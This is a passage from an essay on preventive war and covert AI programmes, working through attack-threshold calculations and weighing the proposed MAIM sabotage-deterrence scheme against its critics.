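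If a state attacked only when it had proof that its rival was building a weapon, the rival would be tempted to build it in secret and reveal it when it was ready. But if the rival always did this, the suspecting state would always attack. Neither policy can last, so the rival sometimes arms in secret and the suspecting state sometimes attacks without proof.

A simplified calculation, which leaves out the bargaining in the full model, shows how much proof the suspecting state needs. An attack is worthwhile if the probability that a programme exists is greater than

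cost of war ÷ (chance that the attack works × loss if the rival gets the weapon)

Suppose a state would lose 20 units from a war and 100 if its rival got the weapon, and an attack would be certain to work. The threshold for attacking is then a 20% chance that the rival is arming. A state that always attacked at exactly that level of suspicion would attack an innocent rival four times out of five. If attacks worked only half the time, the threshold would be 40%, and three in five attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro conclude by this reasoning that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to strike a state that is not arming.

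In a post on Iraq, Debs and Monteiro reject the common view that misperception and other irrational behaviour caused the 2003 war. American leaders expected small losses from a war, feared a large shift in power if Iraq got nuclear weapons, and could not be sure what Iraq was doing. If they put the losses from war at 5 units and the harm from the shift in power at 100, a 5% suspicion of a nuclear programme would have been enough to justify an attack. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. A government that had foreseen losses of 50 units would have needed a 50% suspicion. The United States had stronger evidence against North Korea, which it believed already had one or two nuclear bombs, but did not attack. North Korean artillery could hit the South Korean capital, Seoul, so a war there was bound to cause heavy losses.

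Debs and Monteiro dispute the political scientist David Lake's account of the war, and he replied to them on The Duck of Minerva. Lake's account holds that rational calculation alone cannot explain the war, because both governments misjudged each other so badly. The inspections of 2002–2003 support him, because their lack of findings did little to lower American suspicions. Debs and Monteiro's theory can explain why a state would attack on weak evidence, but not why it would ignore evidence that its suspicion was wrong.

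Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out that most models assume states know how power will shift. In its own model, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and they go to war less often. A state that is unsure whether its rival will keep gaining strength has less reason to fight now. With covert AI research, the suspecting state may doubt both that the programme exists and that it would shift power much.

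### What attacks have achieved

A preventive attack is more likely to work if the target is hard to replace. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, but Iraq responded to losing its reactor in 1981 by starting a secret enrichment programme.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The United States was itself unsure how much damage had been done. A preliminary American intelligence assessment judged that the attacks had delayed the programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

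The attack also made Iran harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The attack did not settle the dispute, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, with several aims.

Data centres are easier to hit than a plant inside a mountain. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power disruption and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). It expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and services were still disrupted ten days later.

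These strikes show that a few drones can put a large commercial data centre out of action, but an AI project could survive such an attack if its owner kept copies of its models and code elsewhere and had spare chips to continue the work. A state that has no spare chips and cannot buy replacements would recover more slowly, so export controls would make an attack more effective. The attackers in the Gulf also had well-known targets and were already at war, so the strikes reveal little about how a government would react to an attack in peacetime.

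### Attacking a covert AI programme

The table applies the same calculation to four imaginary cases. The suspecting state's losses and costs are in arbitrary units.

| Case | Cost of war | Loss if the programme succeeds | Chance that an attack works | Suspicion needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak state, one large weapons plant | 5 | 100 | 90% | 6% |
| Weak state, AI research that could restart elsewhere | 5 | 100 | 30% | 17% |
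| Nuclear-armed rival, same AI research | 60 | 100 | 30% | Attack never worthwhile |
| Nuclear-armed rival, research expected to bring it total dominance | 60 | 1,000 | 30% | 20% |

Weak states are most at risk of being attacked over a program they don't have, as Iraq was in 2003. They have some protection because AI research can restart elsewhere after an attack, but it is also harder for them to prove that they have no covert program. Inspectors can visit a suspected enrichment plant and find it empty, but no search can rule out a small group of researchers with eight chips.

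Between nuclear powers, whether an attack seems justified depends mainly on what leaders think AI can do. In the last row, the 45% suspicion from the earlier example of doubtful evidence would be more than enough to justify an attack, even though the programme was more likely not to exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would go that far. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine fighting a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to the paper, an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

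The leading state could make an attack less tempting by reassuring its rivals. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), rivals might only need to be more confident that a powerful America would not trample them. In the last row of the table, an attack would stop being worthwhile if such assurances cut the expected loss from 1,000 to below 200. A state with a covert programme would find this difficult, because it cannot offer assurances about research it denies doing.

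### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. Each state would refrain from trying to dominate the others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

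MAIM is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on a verifiable system. It can work only if rivals are able to see a dangerous project and damage it without starting a major war, and critics have challenged all three premises.

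Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a project that would justify sabotage is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this point in steps so small that no single one would justify a response, or could hide its data centres. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that general improvements in AI also improve its ability to do AI research, so there may be no clear threshold to watch for. Under the proposal, states could address this by threatening sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

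Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give rivals months or years to respond after automated research begins. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. This is a good answer to the complaint about vague limits, but it does not explain how rivals would detect the project. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI systems serve customers or design their successors. A secret laboratory that uses an ordinary model to design missiles would never cross the limit.

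The case for the second premise is that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr, one of the critics at RAND, doubts that either superpower could do enough damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

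MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, because developers can restore an earlier copy of their model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the United States and China, the two sides often sabotaged each other and continued their projects more slowly, though MIRI admits the sample is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence but also finds it implausible that deterrence could halt progress permanently.

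The threat may also be too weak to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged. If sabotage fails 30% of the time, a determined state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even then, because the state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. Rivals could also make their responses increasingly severe. But MIRI notes that to deter a state that expects to dominate the world, they might have to threaten things other than its AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

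Escalation is also the weakest part of the proposal. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on much the same policy to show that vague threats work. If that policy deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project, and MAIM would then not work against the United States. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles.

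Rehman and his co-authors fear that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They want states to discuss limits in advance and to begin with mild responses, so that a rival can back down. Talks could reduce misunderstandings about projects both sides acknowledge, but a state with a covert programme would probably not join a discussion of when others might attack it.

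Mazarr argues that the United States and China should promise not to attack each other's AI projects and should make themselves harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps, so no single advance will give one country total control. If he is right about the pace, a state has time to wait for better evidence.

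However, he also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect it, which could make mistakes more likely. A rival would have more trouble telling a peaceful project from a dangerous one, and in Debs and Monteiro's theory that uncertainty leads states to attack without proof. Strong walls, air defences and spare data centres would also protect the industry, without hiding it from rivals.
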